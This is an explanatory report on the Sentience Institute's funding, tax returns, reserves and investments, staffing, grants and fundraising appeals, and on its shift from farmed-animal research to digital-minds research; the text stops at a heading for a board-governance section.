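# How the Sentience Institute Is Funded, Governed and Staffed

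## What is the Sentience Institute, and how large has it been?

The Sentience Institute is a small American nonprofit that studies moral circle expansion, the widening of the set of beings whose interests people take into account. Kelly Witwicki and Jacy Reese founded it in June 2017; they later married and now go by Kelly Anthis and Jacy Reese Anthis. Both came from Sentience Politics, a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation. (Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to help others the most.) In 2017 Sentience Politics split into two groups. One kept the name and ran political initiatives in German-speaking Europe, and the other became the institute, with Witwicki as executive director and Reese as research director. In its launch announcement, the institute gave moral circle expansion as its subject and held that neither species nor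 "substrate", the material a mind is made of, should matter. Its scope could therefore include machines from the start.

The founders began with farmed animals because the whole subject was too large to take on at once. The Sentience Institute (2017) reported that in its first months it surveyed Americans about animal farming (47% supported a ban on slaughterhouses) and studied the rise of nuclear power in France for clues about how meat grown from cells might win acceptance. In late 2020 it added a second subject, artificial sentience, which is the capacity of an artificial system to have good or bad experiences, according to *2021 End of Year Summary* (Ladak, 2021). The institute has since preferred the term "digital minds", meaning AI systems that have, or that people see as having, mental faculties such as reasoning, agency or experience. Digital minds were still its focus in 2025, according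 to *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026), though it also continued its long-running survey on animals and food.

### What the tax returns show

The institute is a 501(c)(3) organization, the US tax status of a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts. Most such charities must file a public return each year, Form 990, which reports their income, spending, assets and directors' pay. The public copy omits donors' names. A charity with receipts under $200,000 and assets under $500,000 may file a shorter version, Form 990-EZ. The institute has been both above and below these limits. Cause IQ's *Sentience Institute*, a profile in a nonprofit database, lists full returns for 2019, 2021 and 2022 and short ones for 2020 and 2023. The 2024 return was also short.

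The figures below come from Siviq's *Sentience Institute Inc*, a page that reproduces data from the returns. Net assets are what the institute owned minus what it owed. It reported no debts in any of these years, so its net assets equal its total assets.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Revenue minus expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2018 | $184,785 | $188,418 | −$3,633 | $35,930 |
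| 2019 | $311,462 | $192,618 | +$118,844 | $154,634 |
| 2020 | $137,812 | $94,613 | +$43,199 | $197,833 |
| 2021 | $215,039 | $121,561 | +$93,478 | $339,739 |
| 2022 | $210,779 | $171,641 | +$39,138 | $310,867 |
| 2023 | $188,945 | $264,043 | −$75,098 | $349,145 |
| 2024 | $53,363 | $164,090 | −$110,727 | $378,582 |

Over the seven years, the institute took in about $1.30 million and spent about $1.20 million. Spending halved in 2020, the year the executive director left the staff, then nearly tripled to a peak of $264,043 in 2023, enough to fund a handful of people working from home.

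The revenue column probably varies more from year to year than donations did. Until the institute had its own tax status, the Centre for Effective Altruism was its fiscal sponsor, an established charity that received and held money for it. According to Sentience Institute's *Board Meeting Minutes*, the directors heard in February 2019 that the institute had raised $134,000 in the last quarter of 2018, and that the sponsor was still processing some of it. If the institute counted money when it arrived, as it did in its 2024 return, the table includes some 2018 gifts in 2019 revenue. That would understate fundraising in 2018 and overstate it in 2019 by an unknown amount.

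Revenue dropped 72% between 2023 and 2024, much too large a fall to be explained by a quirk of timing like that. Donations made up $46,641 of the $53,363 received in 2024, enough to pay for 28% of that year's spending.

The latest return that Siviq lists is for 2024, which Jacy Anthis signed on May 11, 2025. The 2025 return was due in May 2026, or in November with an extension. If the institute's income stays low for long, the public record could eventually contain less financial information, because charities with receipts under $50,000 can file a postcard form without financial details, according to ProPublica's page on an unrelated nonprofit, *Institute For Ethics And Emerging Technologies Inc*.

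### Reserves and investments

In 2024, the institute spent $110,727 more than it took in but ended the year with $29,437 more than it started with, which makes the last row of the table look like a mistake.

The institute had $349,145 on January 1, took in $53,363 in revenue during the year and spent $164,090, which would have left $238,418. It finished with $378,582. The return lists the entire $140,164 difference as unrealized gains, which are increases in the market price of investments that the institute still held. Form 990-EZ doesn't count these gains as revenue and reports them separately as another change in net assets. A reader therefore has to check the balance as well as revenue and expenses to see that the institute's assets grew even though it spent about three times its revenue.

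With no further income, $378,582 would last about 2.3 years at the 2024 rate of spending, or a little over 1.4 years at the 2023 rate. Both figures assume the investments hold their value.

The same subtraction works for earlier years, although the results are inferred from the totals and can't distinguish a change in the price of an investment from, for example, a correction to old accounts. The difference was $140 in 2019 and zero in 2020. The first large difference appears in 2021, when net assets rose by about $48,000 more than the surplus explains. In 2022 they fell by about $29,000 despite a surplus of $39,000, which implies a separate loss of roughly $68,000. In 2023 they rose despite a deficit, which implies a separate gain of about $113,000.

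At the board meeting of May 9, 2020, Jacy Anthis mentioned that he was looking into investments for the institute's money. The board met by email that November just to discuss investment strategy. In August 2021 Anthis gave an update on the investments, "especially the risk-return trade-off", and the board decided to keep its strategy until at least the end of the year.

The short return combines cash, savings and investments in one line, so it doesn't show what the institute owned. But the 2024 gain equaled 40% of everything the institute had that January, and the inferred 2022 loss equaled 20%. Swings that large suggest that at least some of its money was in risky investments.

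So far the risk has paid off. From 2021 to 2024 the institute spent about $53,000 more than it took in, but gains outside revenue added about $234,000 (the gains for three of the four years are inferred). Without those gains, it would have ended 2024 with roughly $145,000, enough for less than eleven months of spending. The strategy is risky because investments and donations can fall at the same time. The Sentience Institute (2022) told its supporters that an economic downturn had already been hurting EA funding when FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange and a source of much of the movement's money, collapsed in November 2022. By the subtraction above, 2022 was also the year the institute's own reserves shrank.

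The large reserve had another drawback that the institute did not foresee. The Sentience Institute wrote on its page of past mistakes that it had kept more than 12 months of expenses in reserve for events like the FTX collapse. Some of the funders who provided emergency money after the collapse then gave priority to organizations with smaller reserves. It is debatable whether keeping the reserve was a mistake, since a charity that can pay its staff is in a better position than one that depends on a rescue.

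The institute's first yearly budget, for 2018, included no reserve. That July, Kelly Witwicki told the board that the institute had about $170,000, including money held by the Centre for Effective Altruism, and that this would last until March 2019. In December the institute had $35,930 on its books, enough for a little over two months, not counting gifts its sponsor still held.

### Counting the staff

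At launch, the two founders were the only staff. J. Mohorčich, a researcher with a background in political science, joined in October 2017, and a fourth person arrived in late summer 2018, as the Sentience Institute (2018) noted in its appeal that year. The 2018 budget set all four salaries at $42,000, up $2,000 from the year before. Witwicki told the board that she and Reese would make no more than the senior researchers. She was also wary of paying people whatever they asked for, because men tend to ask for more than women. Jonas Vollmer, a fellow director, warned that other EA organizations had regretted not raising salaries earlier.

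The institute's later size is less clear. By November 2020, it was fully remote, had no administrative staff and had made one hire that year, according to *2020 End of Year Summary* (Anthis, 2020). Siviq's data show that the top officer was paid $52,596 in 2020, more than half of the institute's spending. The directors took no pay in later years.

The sources for 2022 seem to contradict each other. Cause IQ and Give Freely's *Sentience Institute Inc*, both profiles built from that year's return, list one employee, and Give Freely puts total wages at $52,942. But in its own account of 2022, the institute mentions three new hires, a generalist and two researchers, and its expenses were more than three times the wage figure.

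The most likely explanation is that the two cover different people. Form 990 lists the number of employees on a US payroll, so it can leave out a full-time researcher who lives abroad or works as a contractor. The short form, which the institute used for 2023 and 2024, doesn't include the total number of employees.

The 2024 return supports this reading but doesn't confirm it. Salaries and benefits came to $81,805, none of which went to the four directors. The largest other expense was $53,696 for "activities outside the US". The institute reported no foreign office and no separate fees to contractors, so that amount could well include pay for researchers abroad, and perhaps some research costs. Another $17,900 went to research, and travel cost $5,909. Insurance, software, office costs and fees together came to less than $5,000.

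The institute estimated in its *2019 End of Year Summary* (2019) that a new hire cost about $55,000 a year. By 2021, Ladak put the cost of a researcher at about $60,000, including taxes and operations. At that price, the 2024 pay and foreign spending together would cover a little over two full-time researchers, or a larger number working part-time. The institute's total spending in 2021, $121,561, would have covered about two.

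The Sentience Institute's team page has a longer list of six people, the two founders and four researchers. The page is undated, but it describes a book due in September 2023 as forthcoming, so it reflects the institute near its peak. "Staff" can be a loose term here. One researcher was also a doctoral student at a Max Planck institute in Leipzig. Jacy Anthis was a doctoral student at the University of Chicago, and Stanford University lists him as a visiting scholar. He signed the institute's 2024 tax return as "Research Fellow", in a year when it paid him nothing as a director.

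Janet Pauketat, one of the four researchers, still had the title of research fellow in January 2026. Spending in 2024 suggests that the institute had perhaps two to four paid staff, some of them part-time, plus the founders as volunteers. This estimate doesn't account for any cuts or hires since then.

### How the money divided between research and overhead

Most of the institute's end-of-year posts broke its spending down into research, outreach and administration. The posts came out in November or December, so they leave out the last weeks of the year. The table compares each total with the full-year expenses from the tax return. The 2023 figures are from the Sentience Institute (2023), and the others are from the posts already mentioned.

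| Year | Spent when the post appeared | Full-year expenses | Research | Outreach | Administration |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2018 | about $190,000 | $188,418 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| 2020 | $85,363 | $94,613 | 87% | 9% | 3% |
| 2021 | $109,825 | $121,561 | 88.9% | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| 2022 | $154,362 | $171,641 | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| 2023 | $227,762 | $264,043 | 73% | 5% | 22% |

(The 2018 figure for part of the year is slightly higher than the figure for the whole of it, presumably because the institute rounded up.)

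Outreach was heavy in 2018 because Reese published *The End of Animal Farming* that year and toured to promote it. After the tour, well over four-fifths of the money went to research until 2023.

Administration then rose from 5% to 22% of the institute's spending, or from roughly $7,700 to $50,100. Research spending also grew, from about $131,000 to $166,000, but administration accounted for more than half of the increase in total spending that year.

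Some of the jump may be a change in accounting. In 2022 the institute described its administrative costs as insurance, software and a virtual office subscription, and didn't mention staff time. In 2023 it said staff time made up most of every category, including administration. If the generalist hired in 2022 did administrative work in both years, perhaps only the 2023 figure includes it. The earlier figures follow the same pattern. In 2018 Witwicki told the board that about three-quarters of her time would probably always go to overhead, and administration was 18% of spending. In 2020 nobody on the payroll had an administrative job and administration was 3% of spending, so a low figure can mean that a founder was doing the bookkeeping unpaid.

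The posts for 2024 and 2025 give no breakdown of spending, and *2024 End of Year Summary* (Anthis, 2024) is deliberately short. The tax return is no substitute, because the institute reported all $164,090 of its 2024 spending, including insurance and office expenses, as the cost of its research program.

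## Who has funded the institute, and has any charity evaluator recommended it?

At first, the Sentience Institute could not take tax-deductible gifts in its own name. New American charities apply for that status on Form 1023, which the institute's founders did not file until the summer of 2018, about a year after the launch. According to the institute's minutes, the filing was late because the lawyers, who were working for free, kept putting it off. In the meantime, donors gave to the institute's fiscal sponsor, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Legally, these were gifts to CEA, so the institute's own tax returns are a poor guide to its early supporters.

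According to the minutes, Kelly Witwicki told the board in January 2018 that the institute had less money than the founders had thought, because of "a couple of errors", but enough for at least ten months. By July she was comfortable with a budget of a little over $250,000 a year, and the $170,000 then in hand would last about eight months at that rate. The institute spent well under that budget in 2018.

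Witwicki admitted in July that she had been letting the institute's work "speak for itself" and was thinking of fundraising more aggressively. Income was low in the third quarter, but the board wasn't worried because donations tend to come unevenly. The institute raised $134,000 in the last quarter, more than half of its yearly budget. Even so, the founders concluded that they should have kept in closer touch with donors that year; Witwicki had taken about a year to thank one donor.

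### Lewis Bollard's two grants

The earliest grants with a published explanation came from the Animal Welfare Fund. It is part of EA Funds, which lets donors pool their money and have a specialist choose the charities. Lewis Bollard was the specialist at the time. He also led farm animal grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder now called Coefficient Giving.

Bollard compared possible grantees with the top charities listed by Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), a nonprofit that reviews animal charities. He explained in EA Funds' *November 2017* (2017) that, to beat ACE's list, he needed groups that might be at least as promising and could put more additional money to good use. He also wanted groups that needed too little money for Open Philanthropy to spend time on them, and he expected most of these to be "small, esoteric, or high risk".

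The institute received $10,000 of the $150,000 in that round in January 2018. Bollard thought the farm animal movement needed more high-quality research, but he didn't know yet whether the institute would provide it. The founders and their survey of American attitudes to animal farming had impressed him. The institute also needed money immediately, and he generally wanted more start-ups to try new approaches. He called his contribution a "small experimental grant", and it would have covered less than three weeks of the institute's spending that year.

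In the next round, paid in May 2018, the institute received $70,000. Only two other groups got more. In EA Funds' *March 2018* (2018), Bollard wrote that he meant the grant to be enough to support one researcher for a year, although the institute could spend it however it liked. The institute was paying salaries of $42,000, so supporting one researcher would leave $28,000 for taxes and other costs.

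Bollard gave seven times as much money although he still had his main doubt, about how successful the institute would be in expanding the moral circle. He justified the larger grant by saying that the institute was already useful to people in effective altruism who worked on animals. It had collected statistics on factory farming around the world and written case studies of nuclear power and the British antislavery movement. He also liked its essays, including one in which Jacy Reese argued for putting moral circle expansion ahead of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. None of this is evidence that the institute was changing whom society cares about, and Bollard didn't present it as such.

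The two grants together equal 43% of the institute's 2018 revenue, though the institute may have recorded some of the money later because of the sponsorship. The fund does not seem to have given again soon afterward. According to the EA Forum's page on the institute, its total from EA Funds was $80,000 as of July 2022, the sum of Bollard's two grants.

Open Philanthropy later made large grants to half of the other groups that Bollard's fund supported in April 2017, and he thought that such groups often used the fund's money as bridge funding. No Open Philanthropy grant to the institute has turned up. The EA Forum's summary includes none, and Cause IQ's list of funders doesn't include Open Philanthropy. Neither list is complete, so this doesn't rule one out.

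### Later grants

The best-documented later grant came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organizes grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) lists a $50,000 grant from Tallinn to the institute for general support in the first half of 2022.

Five people, called recommenders, each estimated how much good additional money would do at each of the fund's applicants, and revised their estimates as they discussed them. Tallinn estimated the value of deferring to each recommender. Software used these numbers to simulate many ways of delegating the decision, and Tallinn could then adjust the final amounts. The process favors applicants that at least one recommender is excited to fund, so a grant doesn't mean that the whole group was enthusiastic. An asterisk marks any grant that a recommender publicly opposed, and the institute's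 grant has none.

The $50,000 was small for the round, in which the median of the 32 grants was about $206,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's next list, *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022), does not include the institute.

Cause IQ counts five grants to the institute from foundations and other nonprofits and publicly identifies four of them. The table combines these with the grants already described.

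| Source of the money | Amount | Date | Stated purpose |
|---|---:|---|---|
| EA Animal Welfare Fund | $10,000 | January 2018 | Research, as an experiment |
| EA Animal Welfare Fund | $70,000 | May 2018 | One researcher for a year, at the institute's discretion |
| Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $50,000 | First half of 2022 | General support |
| Founders Pledge | $50,000 | Unknown; in Cause IQ by August 2023 | General support |
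| Mercatus Center | $25,000 | Unknown; in Cause IQ by May 2024 | Unknown |
| Fidelity Investments Charitable Gift Fund | $60,100 | Unknown | The recipient's exempt purposes |
| Vanguard Charitable Endowment Program | $50,000 | Unknown | The recipient's exempt purposes |

Founders Pledge is a charity whose members, mostly entrepreneurs, promise to give away part of what they make from selling their companies. It also advises them on where to give. Its grant could reflect its researchers' judgment or one member's wish.

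The Mercatus Center is a more surprising funder. Grantable's *Mercatus Center Inc* (2026) describes it as a libertarian, free-market research center at George Mason University, chaired by the economist Tyler Cowen. But its grants range widely, and the ten largest in 2024 included grants to the Kyiv School of Economics and to Scroll Prize, which runs a contest to read ancient scrolls. A grant of $25,000 is also fairly small for Mercatus, whose average in 2024 was about $69,000.

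The amounts in the table total $315,100, or 24% of the roughly $1.30 million in revenue that the institute reported from 2018 to 2024. The true share may be lower, because some rows may describe the same money. Tallinn's grant and the one from Founders Pledge are both $50,000 for general support, and donors often pay through an intermediary, so the two could be the same grant, though nothing confirms this. Cause IQ's unidentified fifth grant could also add to the total. Either way, most of the institute's income has no publicly known source.

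### Why most individual donors are invisible

Much of the missing money presumably came from individuals. In the public copy of the 2024 tax return, as Siviq reproduces it, the word "RESTRICTED" replaces the donor's name, the donor's address and the size of the gift.

The Fidelity and Vanguard entries are public because both organizations are charities and disclose their grants. They run donor-advised funds, in which a donor puts money into an account and takes the tax deduction right away. Later, perhaps years later, the donor recommends a charity, and Fidelity or Vanguard sends the money and is listed as the giver. The $60,100 under Fidelity's name could have come from one person or several, and the stated purpose is a stock phrase that doesn't show which.

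Smaller gifts are also hard to trace. The institute takes donations through Every.org, an online platform that accepts cards, bank transfers, stock and cryptocurrency. Every.org's page for the institute names only three donors. One of them, Chris Burri, left a message in the voice of "Iris", an AI persona running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. The message describes the gift as Iris's first donation and thanks the institute for its work on "minds like mine". The page doesn't give the amount of the gift.

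### What the public support test can and can't show

The tax return contains one indirect measure of how widely the institute's support is spread. To count as a public charity rather than a private foundation, an organization like this one normally has to get at least a third of its support from the public, measured over five years. A donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of total support, but the full amount counts toward the total.

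Siviq's copy of the 2024 return has the figures needed to follow the calculation:

- The institute received $714,420 in gifts from 2020 to 2024.
- Two percent of that is about $14,288, the most that can count for any one donor subject to the limit.
- Donors who gave more than this exceeded it by a combined $160,460.
- Subtracting the excess leaves $553,960 in public support, or 77.5% of the total.

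The institute easily passed the public support test. It seems to have left investment income out of the total, but even if all of its revenue from those years had counted as support, the result would have been about 69%. However, the test only measures whether a charity is over the legal threshold, so a donor needs other information to judge how fragile the institute is.

The 77.5% figure includes the first $14,288 from every large donor, so it is higher than the share that came from small donors. Donors over the limit gave at least about 24% of all gifts. That is the share if there was only one such donor, who would have given the excess plus the first $14,288, or about $174,700 in total. The share would be 32% with five such donors and 42% with ten. As few as 39 donors could have given all the money, and the institute would still have scored 77.5%.

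The number of people deciding where the money went could be even smaller, because the sponsors of donor-advised funds are public charities, whose gifts are generally exempt from the 2% limit. If one person recommended a $60,100 gift from a Fidelity account between 2020 and 2024, all of it could count as public support, whereas about $45,800 would have exceeded the limit had that person given the money directly.

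The figure was 82.4% the year before. The change doesn't necessarily mean the institute came to rely more on a few people, because the per-donor limit moves with the total. When 2024 entered the five-year window, it replaced 2019, the institute's best year. If nearly all of 2019's revenue was gifts, the limit would have fallen from roughly $19,600 to $14,288, so more of the same large gifts would have counted as excess.

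The size of the known grants is a better reason for concern than the test result. Gifts fell by about $142,300 between 2023 and 2024, and losing three $50,000 gifts would be enough to account for that. The public return doesn't show whether this happened, but a few donors' decisions can determine whether an organization this small has a good year or a bad one.

### Has Animal Charity Evaluators recommended it?

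There is no sign that ACE ever named the institute a standout charity. Until 2023, ACE had two levels of recommendation. Top charities were its best giving opportunities, while standout charities did strong work without reaching that level, according to EA Forum's *Animal Charity Evaluators* (2023). The institute was founded in 2017 and could have earned standout status in any of six yearly rounds, but it does not appear among the charities ACE recommended in any of them.

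Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) counted nine standout charities in the text of its 2017 announcement, but the picture beside it shows only eight logos, none of them the institute's. The ninth charity was almost certainly not the institute either, because ACE named all five of the standout charities it had reviewed that year, and the others kept their status from 2016 reviews, which took place before the institute existed.

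The *2018 Charity Comparison Chart* (2018) from Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) covers four top charities and eight standouts, but not the institute. ACE did not recommend the institute in 2019 either. ACE's *Announcing our 2020 Charity Recommendations* (2020) and *Announcing our 2021 charity recommendations* (2021) also cover groups that ACE reviewed and decided not to recommend, and the institute isn't among those. Nor is it on ACE's full 2022 list of four top and eleven standout charities (Animal Charity Evaluators, 2022). The next year, ACE merged the two levels into a single group of recommended charities.

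The institute's absence from the list doesn't show that ACE rejected it, because ACE reviews only some charities each year and the list also leaves out those it never considered. When a reader asked in 2020 why Compassion in World Farming International was absent, ACE replied that it hadn't considered the group that year. If ACE did review the institute without recommending it, the review could be in the archive of past rounds that ACE describes in *All Charity Reviews*.

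Doing research rather than campaigning wouldn't have disqualified the institute. ACE named Faunalytics, which studies questions that matter to animal advocates, a standout charity in 2015 and a top charity in 2021. In 2017 ACE introduced a "special interest" label for standouts that might appeal to donors who liked long-term or speculative work, and that label would have suited the institute well. The institute's later shift to digital minds probably made a recommendation less likely, since ACE considers charities that help nonhuman animals.

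Bollard was deliberately looking beyond ACE's top charities, so his grants are no substitute for ACE's approval. He told donors who disagreed with his reasoning to give to those top charities instead. Some of the groups he funded alongside the institute later won ACE's recommendation. Sinergia Animal, a campaign group in Latin America that received money in both rounds, became a standout charity in 2018, and Dharma Voices for Animals, a Buddhist group, followed in 2021.

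Before co-founding the institute, Jacy Anthis chaired ACE's board and then worked there as a researcher. Witwicki spoke alongside an ACE employee at an effective altruism conference in 2018. These connections explain why the two organizations are sometimes mentioned together, but they aren't an endorsement.

No other charity evaluator or donor adviser appears to have recommended the institute. Founders Pledge comes closest, since it advises donors and has given the institute a grant, but a grant isn't a public recommendation. Siviq scores the institute against similar nonprofits, placing it in the 70th percentile for asset growth, for example, but describes these scores as "descriptive rather than judgmental". The institute's donation page, where a charity would normally advertise such an endorsement, mentions none.

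## How did the turn to digital minds change its fundraising?

On May 9, 2020, the board discussed moving into artificial sentience. According to the Sentience Institute's minutes, Jacy Anthis argued that the subject was neglected and important in the long term, and that the institute could either add it to farmed animals or switch to it entirely. But he wasn't sure the institute had the right donors or contacts. Ali Ladak, one of the institute's researchers, later wrote in an appeal that at the start, in 2017, the founders hadn't expected to get much funding for artificial sentience.

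Max Daniel, who chaired the board, asked who the audience would be and what the institute could achieve. Anthis said the work would be to build a field, much as researchers were then doing for wild animals. Jorge Lugo, a new director, feared that the institute would lose its momentum in farmed animal advocacy. He suggested moving slowly and trying out the new work first. Kelly Anthis thought the institute could do both to an extent, and Jacy Anthis pointed out that it could easily keep advising animal advocates while its new research was on other topics. Daniel saw a neglected niche that a small, dynamic group could fill.

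The minutes record no vote, but the institute began working on artificial sentience late that year and continued its work on farmed animals. This was close to what Lugo wanted.

### What the institute asked for

The institute makes its yearly appeal in a post reviewing its work, usually during what it calls the giving season, November to January. Most appeals named a target, and some also estimated the institute's room for more funding, the additional money it could use about as well as its present budget. The last column below shows donations for the whole calendar year, as reproduced by Siviq.

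| Year reviewed | Target | Most it said it could use | Purpose | Donations that year |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 2020 | $90,000 | No figure | One more researcher | $100,556 |
| 2021 | $90,000 | $240,000 | Farmed animals and artificial sentience | $190,039 |
| 2022 | $90,000 | $300,000 | Digital minds | $188,238 |
| 2023 | $150,000 | Over $150,000 | Digital minds | $188,945 |
| 2024 | None | No figure | General | $46,642 |
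| 2025 | None | No figure | General | Not yet public |

In 2021 Ladak planned to hire one researcher if the institute met its fundraising target, and more at about $60,000 a year each if it exceeded the target. He called 2021 "a year of particular financial uncertainty" and, in replies to readers, attributed some uncertainty to the institute's growing focus on artificial sentience.

The next appeal came out about two weeks after FTX collapsed, and the Sentience Institute (2022) expected "substantially less funding in the coming months". It still asked for $90,000, but this time only for digital minds. Read literally, its larger request implies that each additional $75,000 would have paid for two or three researchers, which is hard to reconcile with Ladak's $60,000 for one. More likely, it meant $75,000 per researcher, since the $210,000 between the target and the $300,000 ceiling would then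 have covered two or three.

ChatGPT came out five days after that post. A year later, with AI constantly in the news, the Sentience Institute (2023) raised its target to $150,000, but it expected fundraising to stay difficult because of FTX's collapse and the many new AI organizations looking for money. It was also reconsidering the calls it hosted for groups working on digital minds, because interest had declined since the collapse.

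After that the institute stopped naming fundraising targets. In December 2024 Anthis asked for donations in a single sentence, explaining that the focus on research had left "limited time for fundraising". In the next post, published on January 14, 2026, Pauketat asked readers to help keep the "(virtual) lights on". This appeal missed December, the best month to ask American donors for money, because they have to give by the 31st to deduct a gift from that year's taxes.

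No appeal for 2026 had turned up by December 5, 2026, though the institute could be planning another January post.

### Was money really the constraint?

The institute has long said that finding good researchers is easier than finding the money to pay them. Kelly Witwicki told the board this in July 2018 to explain why entry-level salaries were acceptable for the time being. In that year's appeal, the institute said it had found several excellent candidates in its last hiring round but had enough money to hire only one. The argument is therefore older than the turn to digital minds, although later appeals had bigger numbers to support it.

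The 2020 hiring round drew 123 applications, far more than any earlier round, and the institute hired one applicant. Anthis wrote that year that he would have been very happy to hire at least seven of them. In his appeal a year later, Ladak said the same round had included five to fifteen outstanding candidates.

In early 2022, the Sentience Institute had 108 applicants for a generalist position and 98 for research jobs. It hired three people and would have been "thrilled" to hire at least five more from each group. Another 119 people applied for a research job in early 2023. The institute made no offer to several of them whom it could have hired if it had had more money.

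These numbers show that many people wanted to work there. The institute itself judged how many were good enough, in posts written to raise money, but its judgment isn't implausible. Ladak described the typical strong applicant as someone with a new doctorate who faced a very hard academic job market and already cared about animals or moral circle expansion.

The claim about money is harder to accept as it stands. The institute ended 2021 with savings equal to about 2.8 years of its spending, enough to pay five more researchers for a year at the cost per researcher that Ladak gave. It had also taken in more than it spent that year. It could have hired more people but chose to save. That may well have been sensible because it lacked reliable income. Salaries have to be paid every year, and donors can stop giving at any time.

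Ladak's explanation was that the institute's work fell between funders' categories. Its approach wasn't well established in animal advocacy or in longtermism, the view that improving the distant future should be a major moral priority. A funder of farmed animal work would have trouble justifying a survey about robots, and a longtermist might question why the institute also worked on farmed animals. When a reader suggested that effective altruism had plenty of money but was bad at getting it to small nonprofits, Ladak agreed that this could be part of the problem. He also acknowledged that the institute received "a good amount of funding".

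The three grants with known dates are consistent with his account. The Animal Welfare Fund made its two grants before the turn to digital minds, and Jaan Tallinn made his after it. But three grants are too few to confirm the account.

### How farmed animal research survived

The 2021 appeal sought money for work on both digital minds and farmed animals. Ladak described the remaining farmed animal work as "low-hanging fruit", meaning studies that advocates had often suggested but nobody had carried out.

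From 2022, the institute's fundraising target covered digital minds, while farmed animal research continued with support from the donors most excited about it. Their gifts mainly funded the long-running Animals, Food, and Technology survey. In 2023 the institute wrote that earmarked donations, which donors restrict to a stated purpose, were paying for that year's survey and a few other projects on factory farming.

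Earmarking a gift doesn't always increase spending on its stated purpose. If a charity already plans to spend $20,000 on a survey and a donor gives $20,000 for that survey, the charity can spend the gift on the survey and move its own $20,000 to other work. The donor has then in effect funded the other work. In 2022 the institute promised to do its best to ensure that gifts for farmed animals led only to more research on farmed animals. Outsiders can't check whether it succeeded, because the tax returns don't separate spending on farmed animals from spending on digital minds.

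The institute had used earmarked money before, for Jacy Reese's speaking tours in 2018. That money paid for extra work within its main subject, whereas earmarked money after 2022 kept work on its original subject going. Pauketat didn't mention who was paying for the survey in 2025.

### Did the appeals work?

Donations held up at first after the turn to artificial sentience. They rose by 89% in 2021, the first full year with two subjects, and the totals for 2021, 2022 and 2023 were within $2,000 of one another. However, the 2020 total was unusually low, so some of the increase may have been a recovery. The 2021 appeal was for both subjects, so donors could have been giving for either.

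The institute received $707 more in 2023 than in 2022, despite its fear that FTX's collapse would reduce its funding. Its known funding includes no grant from FTX, so the main danger was that other funders suddenly had more organizations asking them for help.

But donations didn't grow from year to year after the institute turned to digital minds, even though it wanted to expand and its costs were rising.

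The tax returns can't show whether the institute met its fundraising targets. Gifts made in December 2022 and January 2023 count toward the same appeal but appear in different years' returns. Each return also includes gifts from the rest of the year and gifts for farmed animals, which the 2022 and 2023 targets left out. The institute's later posts didn't report how much earlier appeals had raised.

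To reach $150,000 in the season that began in November 2023, the institute would have needed at least $103,358 in the last two months of that year, even if every dollar it received in 2024 had arrived in January. That would be 55% of its 2023 donations. A charity that raises much of its money in the winter could receive that share in two months, but there's no evidence that the institute did.

The 2021 appeal probably did better. Ladak had promised one new researcher if the institute reached $90,000, and it hired three people early the next year. It could have paid them from savings or from Tallinn's grant, so the hires are only indirect evidence that the appeal did better.

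The institute had missed a fundraising target even before it turned to digital minds. Its 2018 appeal, the easiest to check, sought $180,000 by the end of December, mainly to start 2019 in a strong position and hire a researcher for quantitative work. The institute raised $134,000 in the last quarter, leaving it at least $46,000 short. By the following April, Witwicki had frozen the hiring round.

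### Why did donations fall in 2024?

Donations fell by 75% in 2024. The turn to digital minds is unlikely to have caused this by itself, since the institute had by then raised about $189,000 a year for three years while working on them. The collapse of FTX is also a poor explanation, unless some donors had made commitments that later ran out, because donations began to fall more than a year after it.

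The institute's explanation, that it had too little time for fundraising, is plausible. But it comes from a post dated December 5, and a brief appeal that late in the year can't have reduced donations in the previous eleven months. If neglect was the cause, it must have started earlier, for example because nobody was keeping in touch with major donors. The institute may also have felt less need to ask for donations because its investments were doing very well that year.

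Competition is another plausible explanation. The institute was already complaining about it in 2023, when donations held steady, but new groups could have attracted its donors later. However, if many donors had gradually moved to other groups, donations would probably have declined more slowly. The sudden drop after three level years looks more like the loss of a few large gifts, though this is only a guess based on the pattern of donations.

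These causes also overlap. A large donor might have left both because a new AI group made a better case and because nobody from the institute had called. Only the institute can distinguish between these causes, but its 2025 return should at least show whether 2024 was a single bad year.

### The new money for digital minds

In May 2025, large funders began to take an interest in the subject the institute had struggled to fund. Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, formed the Digital Sentience Consortium with Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund. *Digital Minds in 2025* (Caviola, Saad and Millership, 2026) calls the consortium's request for applications the first large-scale funding call devoted to AI consciousness, sentience and moral status.

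Longview Philanthropy's *Digital sentience funding opportunities* offered research fellowships, fellowships for people changing careers, and funding for applied projects, with a deadline of July 9. Existing organizations could apply for new programs. The research fellowships were mainly for technical fields, but Longview's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience* also invited exceptional social scientists and listed research on how society will interact with sentient AI as an example. The institute had done that kind of work for years. A fellow paid through a university would get a salary of $55,000 to $100,000, which could exceed the total the institute raised in 2024.

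The funders had a different view of what was holding the field back. Granted AI's *Digital Sentience Fund*, a grant listing that reproduces Longview's text, describes talent as the "top bottleneck". But it also mentions about $2.5 million in projects that Longview had vetted after the call and that were still unfunded, so money was evidently short too, even for work a specialist funder liked.

Nothing public indicates that the institute received any of the consortium's money. Caviola and his co-authors, including Bradford Saad, who had worked for the institute, mention its blog posts and an appearance in *The Guardian* but no grant. Pauketat thanked "generous donors" without naming them. According to the EA Forum, Macroscopic Ventures gave about $30 million across all its causes in 2025. The forum's short list of Macroscopic's past grants doesn't include the institute. None of these sources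 gives a full list of recipients, and the institute may never have applied.

The institute had another chance at funding in 2026, when Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* asked for work on public opinion and was open to general funding for organizations with a good track record. The institute has surveyed Americans about the moral status of AI since 2021, so it would have been a natural applicant. The request closed on July 24. Longview expected typical grants of $50,000 to $2 million and hasn't named the recipients.

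## How has the board run the institute?

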